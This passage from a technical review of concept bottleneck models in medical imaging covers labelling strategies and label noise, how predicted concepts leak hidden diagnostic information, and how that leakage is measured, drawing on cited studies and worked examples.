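Other groups report much higher agreement. *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, a study of solid lung nodules under a centimetre across, gives a kappa of 0.77 for lobulation and above 0.80 for margin and spiculation. Radiologists can therefore agree reasonably well on lobulation. Training, definitions and the choice of cases probably explain much of the difference between groups. Even in that study, three radiologists disagreed in 179 cases about whether the density was homogeneous. When they classified the same nodules a second time, the three changed their own answers in 60, 45 and 32 cases respectively.

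The LIDC-IDRI lung collection deals with disagreement by keeping every reader's score. Four radiologists rated its nodules on nine characteristics, according to *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics, and 3D CNNs*. For the 2,664 nodules that Ali and colleagues started from, four complete sets of ratings would come to almost 96,000 scores. Most developers then reduce the scores to one value per concept. Ma and Gilhuijs, for instance, take the median and count spiculation as present at 3 or more on the five-point scale. If the four readers give a nodule 2, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2.5 and the label is "no". If one of the 2s had been a 3, the label would be "yes". The encoder receives only the resulting 0 or 1, which doesn't show that the readers disagreed.

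### How noisy labels limit the encoder

Suppose readers record the wrong value for a finding in a fraction ρ of images, at random. If *p* is the true probability that an image shows the finding, the share of "yes" labels among images like it is

$$q = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,(1-p)$$

An encoder trained on these labels learns to predict *q* instead of *p*. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it predicts 0.90 for a clearly spiculated edge and 0.10 for a perfectly smooth one. In the breast-lesion example, where the margin had a weight of 3.0, the spiculated edge would add 2.7 to the malignancy sum instead of 3.0, and the smooth edge would add 0.3 instead of 0.

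Random errors of this kind don't change the order of the images, so more training data can largely make up for them. They still limit measured performance, because even a perfect encoder would match only 90% of equally noisy test labels. Consistent errors are worse. If one reader calls every slightly uneven edge spiculated, the encoder learns that reader's threshold, and more images from the same reader only reinforce it.

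Good labels don't guarantee a good encoder either. On BUS-BRA, a public ultrasound collection, Lai and colleagues found that their experts' margin labels alone separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.803, but their models hardly learned to predict those labels. The models predicted the exact combination of margin options in 27% of cases, while always guessing the most common combination would have been right in 60%. For shape, the models were right in 68% of cases, while always guessing the most common shape would have been right in 70%. This may be partly because the collection supplied only 732 cases for development, and partly because the training focused on diagnoses after correction.

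### A few labels plus disease statistics

A textbook can't say whether a particular mass is spiculated, but it can say roughly how often malignant masses are. Ma and Gilhuijs train a concept bottleneck model on such frequencies together with a small number of ordinary labels. The training loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{frequency}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{anchor}}$$

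The diagnosis loss covers all patients, the concept loss covers only those with concept labels, and the frequency loss covers the rest. For each concept, the frequency loss compares the average predicted value over the unlabelled malignant cases in a training batch with the concept's known frequency among malignant cases, and does the same for benign cases. If 60% of malignant masses are spiculated and a batch contains ten unlabelled malignant masses, the ten predictions should average 0.6. The loss does not depend on which masses get the high values.

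The last term concerns the label head. Instead of random starting weights, the head begins with weights taken from the statistics:

$$w_k = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{malignant} \mid \text{finding } k \text{ present}) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{malignant} \mid \text{finding } k \text{ absent})$$

The logit of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the inverse of the logistic function. If 80% of masses with a finding and 30% of masses without it are malignant, the starting weight is about 2.2. The anchor loss gently pulls the weights back toward their starting values if training moves them.

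Ma and Gilhuijs tested the method on masses and calcifications from CBIS-DDSM, a public mammography collection, and on LIDC-IDRI lung nodules. They gave the model concept labels for 0, 5, 10, 20, 50, 75 or 100% of the training patients. With labels for 10% of patients, the average AUROC for the concepts was 0.741 for masses, 0.787 for calcifications and 0.642 for nodules. A standard concept bottleneck model given the same labels reached 0.619, 0.650 and 0.597. The table shows averages over the four lowest settings, from 0 to 20%, and the results when they changed one part of the method.

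| Average concept AUROC | Masses | Calcifications | Lung nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.547 |
| Full method | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| Without the frequency loss | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.619 |
| With random starting weights | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.603 |
| With frequencies from general radiology knowledge | 0.681 | 0.726 | 0.626 |

Most of the gain comes from the head's starting weights, and the frequency loss adds little once they are in place. This is probably because random weights do not tie the slot named "spiculated" to spiculation. If the head starts with a large positive weight on that slot, the encoder can lower the diagnosis loss by raising the slot's value for malignant-looking masses, which moves the slot roughly toward representing spiculation.

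The method saves less labelling than the 0% setting suggests. The first four rows use frequencies taken from the training patients' concept labels, so someone had already labelled those patients. The last row is the fairer test for a hospital without concept labels. In that row, the method loses some of its advantage on mammograms and almost none on lung nodules, and it still clearly beats the standard model.

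On mammograms, these differences barely affected the diagnoses. The standard model's diagnostic AUROC averaged 0.819 for masses and 0.763 for calcifications, compared with 0.825 and 0.758 for the full method. A developer who checked only these diagnoses would have had little reason to prefer the model whose findings were more often right. Better concepts came with clearly better diagnoses only on lung nodules (0.773 against 0.672).

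### Statistics and no individual labels

Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, use no concept labels for individual images. Their method starts from a table of how often each finding occurs with each diagnosis. For every training image, it draws a random list of findings according to the frequencies for that image's diagnosis, then uses the list to emphasise the matching image features. If a finding occurs in 97% of melanomas, it will be on the list for about 97 of every 100 melanoma images. The loss also penalises the encoder when its average predictions for a diagnosis differ from the frequencies in the table. After training, the model needs only the image as input.

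Two of the datasets, PH² and WBCatt, came with expert concept labels, which the researchers used to check the results. PH² is the small set of mole images that Patrício and colleagues also used, and WBCatt contains 10,198 images of five types of white blood cell. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Training signal for the concepts | Moles: concepts | Moles: diagnosis | Blood cells: concepts | Blood cells: cell type |
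|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for each image | 75.4 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Frequencies only | 69.0 | 45.2 | 79.0 | 95.2 |
| None (best vision-language model) | 43.8 | – | 41.4 | – |

A model trained only on concept frequencies can learn much of what it would learn from individual labels. On blood cells, it classifies almost as well, probably because the type of a white blood cell largely determines the shape of its nucleus and the colour of its granules. Koh and colleagues relied on a similar link between species and appearance when they gave every bird of a species the same attributes.

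Melanomas vary more, and the F1 for their diagnosis fell from 77.1 with full labels to 45.2 with frequencies. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and to unreliable frequencies for the signs that matter most. The F1 for irregular dots and globules, a sign of melanoma, was only 48. With a different label head, the F1 for the diagnosis was 87.5 with frequencies and 90.0 with full labels. This head queries one concept at a time, choosing the most informative one next, and can avoid concepts that the encoder predicts badly.

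Statistics have a more basic limit, which is that an encoder can match them without learning to detect the finding. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, and a finding occurs in 60% of the malignant ones and 10% of the benign ones. An encoder could ignore the finding, predict the diagnosis perfectly, and output 0.6 for every malignant lesion and 0.1 for every benign one. It would match the frequency table exactly. Its output would contain only the diagnosis, but would still score an AUROC of 0.775 for the finding, because most lesions with the finding are malignant and most without it are benign. Concept AUROCs in the 0.7s, like those for the mammograms above, therefore don't prove that an encoder has learned to detect the finding. Individual labels can rule this out because they distinguish a malignant lesion that has the finding from one that doesn't.

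### Borrowing labels from similar images

Semi-supervised learning uses labelled and unlabelled examples together. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to placenta accreta spectrum, a pregnancy complication that can cause severe bleeding. The team collected 671 ultrasound scans, each with one of three severity grades and values for 45 concepts. The concepts came from a medical vision-language model, and two senior obstetric radiologists confirmed them.

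Their method estimates the findings of an unlabelled scan by averaging the labels of the labelled scans with the most similar image features, giving closer scans more weight. Suppose the three nearest scans lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the first and third show lacunae (irregular blood-filled spaces in the placenta). The weights are proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the unlabelled scan gets a value of 1.25/1.75, or about 0.71, for lacunae. Researchers call such a value a pseudo-label.

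The second component handles relations between concepts. The model is a variant of the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It groups concepts whose vectors are similar and uses information from the others in a group to represent each concept. It records these groups in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points.

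Yang and colleagues hid the concept labels of a growing share of the training scans but kept all the severity grades. With concept labels for 10% of the training scans, about 47 of them, their model reached a concept AUROC of 0.644. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 0.576 with 10% of the labels and 0.646 with all of them. With 10% of the labels, their model graded severity correctly in 76.9% of cases, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary network.

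That is a large saving in labels, but the new model's concept AUROC was low even with every label, at 0.715. On a public set of 254 breast-ultrasound images, it was 0.567 with 10% of the labels and 0.641 with all of them.

This weakness doesn't show in accuracy figures, because most findings are absent from most images and a model that nearly always answers "no" will usually be right. With concept labels for 1% of the placenta scans, about five scans, the model's accuracy on individual findings was 70%, but its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing. On a set of skin photographs, accuracy was 86% and AUROC was 0.505.

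Pseudo-labels work best when images that look alike overall also have the same findings. But two scans may look alike because they came from the same machine or show the placenta in the same position, and still differ in the small detail that a concept describes. Yang and colleagues expect more pseudo-labels to be wrong when the unlabelled scans come from a different population or scanner.

### Concepts from radiology reports

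Radiologists have already described millions of scans in words. For chest x-rays, Rafferty and colleagues had a radiologist choose the concepts, then searched the reports for set phrases. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build the vocabulary. They gave it the findings sections of about 48,000 distinct CT reports and asked it to list the observations in each. Removing exact duplicates left 376,194 phrases, including negated ones and many near-repetitions.

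The system trains on scans and reports from 38,317 patients, with no manual labels, and learns to give each scan and its report similar numerical codes. It can then score any scan against a phrase by how close their codes are. It represents a scan as a blend of all 376,194 phrases, each weighted by its similarity to the scan, so it isn't a conventional concept bottleneck model, which has a fixed slot for each finding.

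The scores are useful for large abnormalities. For 18 chest findings, the average AUROC was 0.749 on patients from the same source as some of the training data and 0.689 on patients from another institution. For consolidation, the AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.81, respectively. Wu and colleagues also compared the scores with the volume of each abnormality, as outlined by annotators. The correlation was 0.58 for consolidation, which can fill much of a lung, but 0.17 for lung nodules.

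An enormous vocabulary also makes it easy to diagnose for the wrong reasons. Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the scan representations to predict 221 conditions from patients' records, then looked for the phrase that best matched each classifier. They found only 97 different phrases across the 221 best matches. One phrase about calcified arteries was the best match for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Calcified arteries are common in older people, so these classifiers may have been estimating age and general ill health. The audit can't confirm this for any individual patient, since it compares the phrases with each classifier as a whole.

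The researchers then limited each classifier to phrases that clinical rules linked to the condition. This was possible for 86 conditions, with a median of 1,744 phrases, less than half a per cent of the total. The average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the full vocabulary. Clinical expertise was still useful, but for choosing the vocabulary, which takes far less time than labelling every scan.

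Reports also leave out information that a form would require. Radiologists write down what they think the referring doctor needs to know, so a report that doesn't mention lobulation may mean that the nodule was smooth or that the radiologist didn't think lobulation was worth mentioning. The readers in Lai and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to answer every field or mark it as not assessable.

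### Adding detail with a vision-language model

Some developers keep the expert labels and use a model to supplement them. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) had one radiologist, with no second reader, label the lesions in BUS-BRA's 1,875 images for 15 yes-or-no concepts, producing about 28,000 labels. A vision-language model then wrote a short report for each image, using the image, the findings present, the diagnosis and a summary of the BI-RADS guideline. They trained the image encoder on both the reports and the labels. The reports were meant to teach the encoder how findings relate to one another, which yes-or-no labels do not show.

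The reports helped a little. In a version that diagnosed from the concepts alone, they raised the AUROC from 91.8% to 92.0% on ultrasound and from 81.8% to 83.1% on mammograms. The full system, MedCBR, reached 94.2% and 84.0%, but it diagnoses directly from the image features, so correcting a concept would not change the diagnosis.

The method doesn't reduce the number of labels, and Harmanani and colleagues list its dependence on them as a limitation. It also removes the blinding that Lai and colleagues took care to preserve. A model that is given a malignant diagnosis can describe the lesion's edge in terms that fit the diagnosis, and the encoder then learns from that description.

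### Concepts without any labels

The cheapest approach, which Patrício and colleagues used for moles, uses a pretrained vision-language model to estimate whether each concept applies. CLIP, the best known of these models, places a picture and a matching text close together in a shared numerical space. The concept value is the similarity between an image and a description such as "a mass with a spiculated margin". A label-free concept bottleneck model trains its encoder to reproduce these similarities, then fits an ordinary label head on top.

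Label-free concept bottleneck models work tolerably on bird images but badly on ultrasound. On the bird dataset CUB, Harmanani and colleagues list an accuracy of 74.3% for a label-free model and 62.9% for a standard one. On the ultrasound dataset BUS-BRA, the label-free model's AUROC was 60.0%, against 84.8% for the standard model, and on mammograms it was 70.0% against 79.6%. AdaCBM, an adapted version that adds a trainable layer to suit medical images, reached 87.9% on ultrasound. A fairer comparison for AdaCBM is a concept bottleneck model that also starts from CLIP but has the expert labels, which reached 91.8%.

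These figures concern the diagnosis, and results for the concepts themselves are worse when the findings are fine details. Ma and Gilhuijs tested Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on mammograms and their reports, and CT-CLIP, its counterpart for chest CT, without further training (zero-shot). Both scored a concept AUROC of about 0.50 on the details of masses, calcifications and nodules, which is no better than chance. In Wu and colleagues' tests, CT-CLIP averaged 0.727 on 18 chest findings. It seems to have learned enough from reports to recognise fluid around a lung, but not to judge the edge of a nodule a few millimetres wide.

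Fluent text from general-purpose models can hide the problem. Harmanani and colleagues asked several models to diagnose breast images using the BI-RADS guideline, and a radiologist graded the explanations. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, got nearly full marks for following the guideline on ultrasound, but it detected only 35% of the cancers, while radiologists detected 94%. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that such models choose findings that make a tidy explanation, even when the image doesn't support them.

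Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared model-generated labels with expert labels more broadly in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* They used no medical images, but they gave every method the same list of concepts as the experts, so a poor choice of concepts can't explain the results. Label quality depended heavily on the images. On birds, the labels from Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On photographs of celebrities, the best of the three models reached a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On simple computer-drawn shapes, which should be the easiest for a person to label, the best precision was 0.32.

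Debole and colleagues then trained concept bottleneck models on this kind of supervision. On the celebrity photographs, a label-free model identified the person's gender with an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a model with expert labels, but its concept score was 0.41, compared with 0.75. Several of the concept scores in the study are well below 0.5, which for an ordinary AUROC would mean ranking images backwards, so they are safer to read as a comparison between methods than as absolute values. The comparison still agrees with the mammography results of Ma and Gilhuijs in showing that a model can give good answers from bad concepts. Debole and colleagues also measured more leakage in some of the models without expert labels, though not on every dataset.

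All these tests used fairly small or older models. Debole and colleagues expected that larger ones might label images better but use more computing power, and vision-language models have improved much since then. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would describe a lesion's margin. Patrício and colleagues' results on moles also suggest that training on relevant images helps, since their best concept scorer was a vision-language model already fine-tuned on dermatoscope pictures.

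### What cheaper labels leave out

Shortening the list of concepts often reduces the labelling work. In SkinCon, a set of skin photographs, two dermatologists labelled 48 concepts across 3,205 images. Yang and colleagues followed earlier work in using only the 22 concepts that occur in at least 50 images. The other 26 were too rare to learn from, although a rare sign can settle a diagnosis. Methods that use fewer labelled images leave more concepts too rare to learn, because a finding present in 2% of patients will appear only about once in a random sample of 50.

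Two teams can also label the same images with different concepts. Harmanani and colleagues used 15 concepts for BUS-BRA, including skin thickening and a halo around the lesion, which are not among the six fields on Lai and colleagues' form. The 15 concepts don't include orientation, which is one of the six fields. Lai and colleagues found that the experts' orientation labels alone separated malignant from benign lesions in BUS-BRA with an AUROC of 0.712.

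Other ways to save on labelling keep a concept's name but make its meaning less exact. A five-point spiculation score becomes a yes or no, a pseudo-label reflects what similar scans showed, and any set of predictions with the right average meets a frequency target. Without expert labels, developers can't tell how far the meaning has shifted. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also trained models on HAM10000 and a chest x-ray collection, using frequencies obtained from a language model such as ChatGPT. Neither dataset has concept labels, so they could report only how well the models diagnosed. Even a method that trains without labels needs a carefully labelled test set, which is much smaller than a training set but must be labelled by the same expert readers.

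The evidence favours spending a limited budget on full, blinded labels for a modest sample, then using statistics or similar images to get more out of them. In both mammography and placenta ultrasound, this gave better concepts than the same labels alone. There is still pressure to leave findings out, and an incomplete list of concepts makes the encoder more likely to leak information.

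## How can a predicted concept carry hidden information?

Information leakage occurs when a predicted concept contains information beyond the concept's true value and the label head can use it. For example, a breast-lesion model might see two lesions with equally smooth margins but predict 0.15 for "margin not circumscribed" in the one without calcifications and 0.20 in the one with them. If the head has learned to use that difference, the diagnosis depends partly on calcifications, but the display shows only the margin.

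Leakage takes two forms, which mutual information can describe. Let *Ĉ*ᵢ be the predicted value of concept *i*, *C*ᵢ its true value and *Y* the label. In concepts-task leakage, the predicted concept contains more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

In interconcept leakage, two predicted concepts contain more information about each other than the true concepts do:

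$$I(\hat{C}_i;\hat{C}_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

The comparison with the true concepts is necessary because findings often occur together. If lesions with an irregular shape usually have an irregular margin too, even a perfect margin value gives some information about shape, and only information beyond that amount is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines the second form slightly differently, as how much the predicted value of one concept reveals about the true value of another.

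### A diagnosis that depends on an unlabelled finding

In a hypothetical example, a patient has a disease if either of two findings, C and U, is present. Each finding occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. Experts have labelled C in the training images, but U isn't on the list of concepts. The encoder can detect both findings in the image but outputs a single value, which is supposed to be the probability of C.

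| C | U | Disease | Value for C | Diagnosis | Diagnosis after a clinician enters the true C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 | Yes | **No** |
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 | No | No |

Each row covers a quarter of the patients. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the predicted concept is right in every row, so a test of concept accuracy would show no errors. The head diagnoses the disease whenever the predicted value is above 0.25, and its diagnosis is also right in every row.

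Predictions of the disease from the true value of C can be at most 75% accurate, because all patients with C have the disease but so do half of those without C. The true concept contains 0.31 bits of information about the disease, while the predicted concept contains 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine the disease exactly. The extra 0.5 bits are information about U, which the concept set leaves out, and they reach the head through the predicted value of C.

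A clinician looking at a patient in the third row sees a value of 0.4, checks the image and correctly finds that C is absent, as the model had already predicted. Entering this changes the value to 0, which is below 0.25, so the diagnosis changes to "no disease" although the patient has the disease. If clinicians entered the true value of C for every patient, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

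Parisini and colleagues give a clinical example of the same problem. A model receives only a local biopsy, and its predicted tumour grade, which is meant to describe how abnormal the tumour cells look, also encodes signs of metastasis (spread to other parts of the body). A pathologist who saw a surprisingly high grade would look for more abnormal cells and might not find them. Entering the correct, lower grade would then also remove the information about metastasis.

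### Why training produces leakage

A yes-or-no finding contains at most 1 bit, but a predicted value between 0 and 1 can take many levels and so carry more information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each part of the layer to predict its concept but doesn't require that part to exclude everything else. In the worst case, the part assigned to one concept could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

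Joint training also rewards the encoder for using this spare capacity. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, gives the example of a model that must distinguish cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts can't separate them. But the encoder can give cats a slightly higher value for fur than for tail, and do the reverse for dogs. The head can then tell them apart by comparing the two values. These small shifts make the concept predictions slightly worse and the label predictions much better, so the total loss falls.

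To calculate the size of this trade for findings C and U, suppose that an encoder without leakage outputs 0.9 when C is present and 0.1 when it is absent, whatever the value of U. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

| Average loss | Without leakage | With leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.105 | 0.207 |
| Label (lowest possible) | 0.347 | Close to 0 |

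The concept loss rises because the leaky encoder assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the absence of C in the third row. The label loss falls because the head's predictions are no longer at chance for half of the patients. In joint training, leakage therefore lowers the total loss when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 3.4.

A developer could choose a larger λ, but the encoder could then leak information through a smaller change in its output. If it output 0.11 in the third row instead of 0.4, the concept loss would rise by only about 0.003. Leakage would then lower the total loss for any λ up to about 124, as long as the head could distinguish 0.10 from 0.11.

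### One concept that does the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found evidence of this in Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray task. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a predictor given the expert's true value for that concept. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted arthritis grade, where lower is better.

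| | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well from any one concept as from all ten. The clearest case is the tenth concept. Predicting the grade from its true value gave an error of 0.80, while the joint model's error using that concept was 0.44.

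Most of the joint model's advantage probably came from information about the grade other than the severity of the findings. Severity may explain part of the gap, because an expert scores a finding in a few coarse steps, while the model's value is continuous and may record severity more finely. But the sequential model's values are continuous too, and its error with the tenth concept was still 0.75.

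Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that achieves the goals of concept bottleneck models. Independent and sequential training both train the encoder without diagnoses, so neither rewards it for passing on information about them. The sequential model did slightly better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, but Margeloiu and colleagues regarded its performance as similar.

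### Leakage from an encoder that never saw the task

Later the same year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that keeping the diagnosis away from the encoder does not prevent leakage. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They used only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a head given the correct values could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

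With sequential training, Mahinpei and colleagues' model was right 69% of the time. A soft value reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", so digits other than 4 can get different values from one another. The values for "is a 4" correlated (−0.72) with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and those positions alone were enough to tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

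Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment with similar results. Accuracy was 67% with soft values and fell to about 50% when they rounded the values to yes or no. They also built a simpler case from four clusters of points, two with the concept and two without. The clusters in each pair have opposite labels and lie at different distances from the concept boundary, so the distance helps to predict the label even though the concept alone doesn't. Accuracy in this case was 86% with soft values and 50% with rounded ones.

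Leakage of this kind also grows with the number of concepts, even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues created concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images, then trained models to tell odd from even digits.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
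| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels directly reached 99%. The yes-or-no column shows that many arbitrary concepts can together describe an image fairly well. The true concept values contain that information too, so this isn't leakage as defined above. The additional accuracy in the last column comes from leakage.

These results undermine a natural way of learning from a concept bottleneck model. Mahinpei and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from movement data, with "increased tremors" as a concept. Even if the predicted tremor value predicts the disease very well, we can't conclude that tremors and the disease are strongly correlated in the data, because the value may be useful for other information it contains.

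### Two early remedies that failed

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether giving the missing information its own place in the model would keep it out of the concepts. They generated three independent numbers for each example and defined three concepts, each indicating whether one of the numbers was positive. The label was "yes" if at least two of the numbers were positive. They first trained a joint model with labels for only two of the concepts. It reached an AUROC of 0.999, although the true values of those two concepts allow at most 0.875.

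Each of the two predicted concepts could be used to predict the missing third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75. Each also predicted the other with an AUROC of about 0.65, although the true concepts were independent and without leakage the AUROC would have been 0.5. This interconcept leakage remained at a similar level even when the model had labels for all three concepts.

The researchers then gave the model a third, unlabeled value that it could have used to represent the missing concept. When they repeated the training, the third value did not reliably represent that concept, and the other two still predicted it with AUROCs of about 0.68 and 0.69.

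The second remedy was concept whitening, which forces the concept values to be uncorrelated. The task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. The concept labels covered "is a 1" and "is a 2", but not "is a 3". Mahinpei and colleagues trained a separate network to identify all three concepts from single parts of the whitened layer, and its accuracy was over 95% for every concept and every part.

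Whitening failed partly because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. The single number displayed for each concept also summarised a larger map of values, and the rest of the model could use the whole map. The leakage also distorted the model's apparent reasoning. The final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the task. Developers have since proposed other remedies, which have their own drawbacks.

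### Accurate concepts from the wrong part of the image

A predicted concept can carry information about other parts of an image only if it depends on them. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this on bird images by drawing saliency maps for individual concepts that the model had predicted correctly. The maps for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and those for leg colour did not focus on the legs. This happened with both joint and independent training, so training the concepts to help predict the species can't have been the only cause. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may not be suited to this purpose, which is a serious reservation because such maps can be unreliable.

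Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a more direct test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They blacked out parts of the bird and measured how much the concept values changed. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a covered tail. Raman and colleagues explain that it inferred the colour from the bird's head and body.

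A predicted concept can carry hidden information when concepts are correlated. If birds with black heads nearly always have black tails, an encoder can predict tail colour accurately without using the tail. The bird labels make this more likely because they are identical for all birds of a species. Clinical models can have the same fault, as Tonmoy and colleagues found for breast ultrasound. On photographs of everyday objects, by contrast, covering the named object had a clearly larger effect than covering another one (0.144 against 0.095).

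Raman and colleagues also tested computer-drawn images in which each position contained a triangle or a square, chosen independently so that the concepts were uncorrelated. The models predicted every concept perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes to pixels outside a concept's region that would most disrupt its value. These worst-case changes shifted the value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models. Covering an unrelated shape in the same kind of image moved the value by only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for covering the relevant shape.

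Raman and colleagues treat this problem as separate from leakage. If an encoder infers tail colour from the head, its output may give the label predictor no information beyond the tail's colour. But that output still depends on parts of the image that the encoder should ignore, and joint training can turn this dependence into a signal about the label.

### Errors, uncertainty and shortcuts

An encoder can predict a concept wrongly without leaking information. If it overlooks spiculated margins at random in a tenth of lesions, its margin value contains less information about the diagnosis than the true margin does, so the head has nothing extra to use. A clinician who corrects the value should usually improve the diagnosis. Leakage can also occur without any errors, as it did for finding C.

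Concept errors can leak information when they follow a pattern. Suppose the encoder reports C as present whenever U is present. The concept is then wrong for a quarter of patients, and those errors contain exactly the information the head needs. Rounding the concept value to yes or no would not remove that information. A test of concept accuracy would detect these errors, but not a difference between 0.1 and 0.4.

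A value of 0.4 can also reflect real uncertainty, for instance when the image is blurred. In that case, about 40% of the patients with that value would have the finding. In the example, none of them has it, so comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies would expose the leakage. The same check would probably miss the weaker signal of 0.11.

Uncertainty can help with a diagnosis, which makes leakage harder to define. Lockhart and colleagues created data in which the concept was impossible to determine for all examples with one label and easy to determine for those with the other. A model that passed on a single yes or no was 52% accurate. When they repeated each yes-or-no prediction with random parts of the network switched off and passed on the average, accuracy rose to 95%. They don't consider this leakage, because the average reflects real doubt about the concept. By the formula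 above, it would count as concepts-task leakage, because the predicted concept contains more information about the label than the true concept does.

Researchers disagree about how leakage relates to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but may fail elsewhere. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) call leakage "an instance of shortcut learning". In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) also say it can be seen as a form of shortcut learning, because the model uses a concept differently from how an expert would. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that shortcuts affect neural networks in general, and that equating the two obscures where shortcuts come from.

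The narrower meaning of "shortcut" is more useful for clinical models because shortcuts and hidden information can occur separately. Finding U is a real sign of the disease and would be just as informative at another hospital, so relying on it is not a shortcut, even though the information is hidden. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) study the opposite case in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, where a bird classifier relies on background concepts such as "beach" or "grass". These are shortcuts, since a waterbird on grass is still a waterbird, but they are listed among the concepts, so an expert can find and remove them.

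Both problems can occur together. If sonographers at one hospital place measurement marks mainly on suspicious lesions, an encoder's margin value could also reflect whether a mark is present. The model would be using an unreliable clue labeled as a legitimate finding. Deleting a shortcut from the list of concepts can have a similar result, because the remaining concepts may still carry some of its information, as Enouen and Galhotra warn.

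## How is leakage measured?

Tests of concept accuracy don't detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models on 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn images of simple coloured objects. Both models had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and the task. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's task accuracy didn't change and the other's fell by 0.674, to about a third. Every predicted value was already on the correct side of the yes-or-no threshold, so the second model's label head must have relied on differences between values on the same side.

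Very high concept accuracy can even be a warning sign. All CUB photographs of a species share one list of attributes, so a model that recognises the species can get every concept right without using the beak or the wings. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these lists with the labels that annotators gave each photograph and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They conclude that a model can score well above 82% on the shared lists only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

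To measure leakage, researchers have to compare the information in the predicted concepts with the information in the true ones. They have proposed several ways to do this, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues turn the two forms of leakage into two scores. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) score for concept *i* is

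$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i}{H(Y)}\right), \qquad \text{where } \Delta_i = I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)$$

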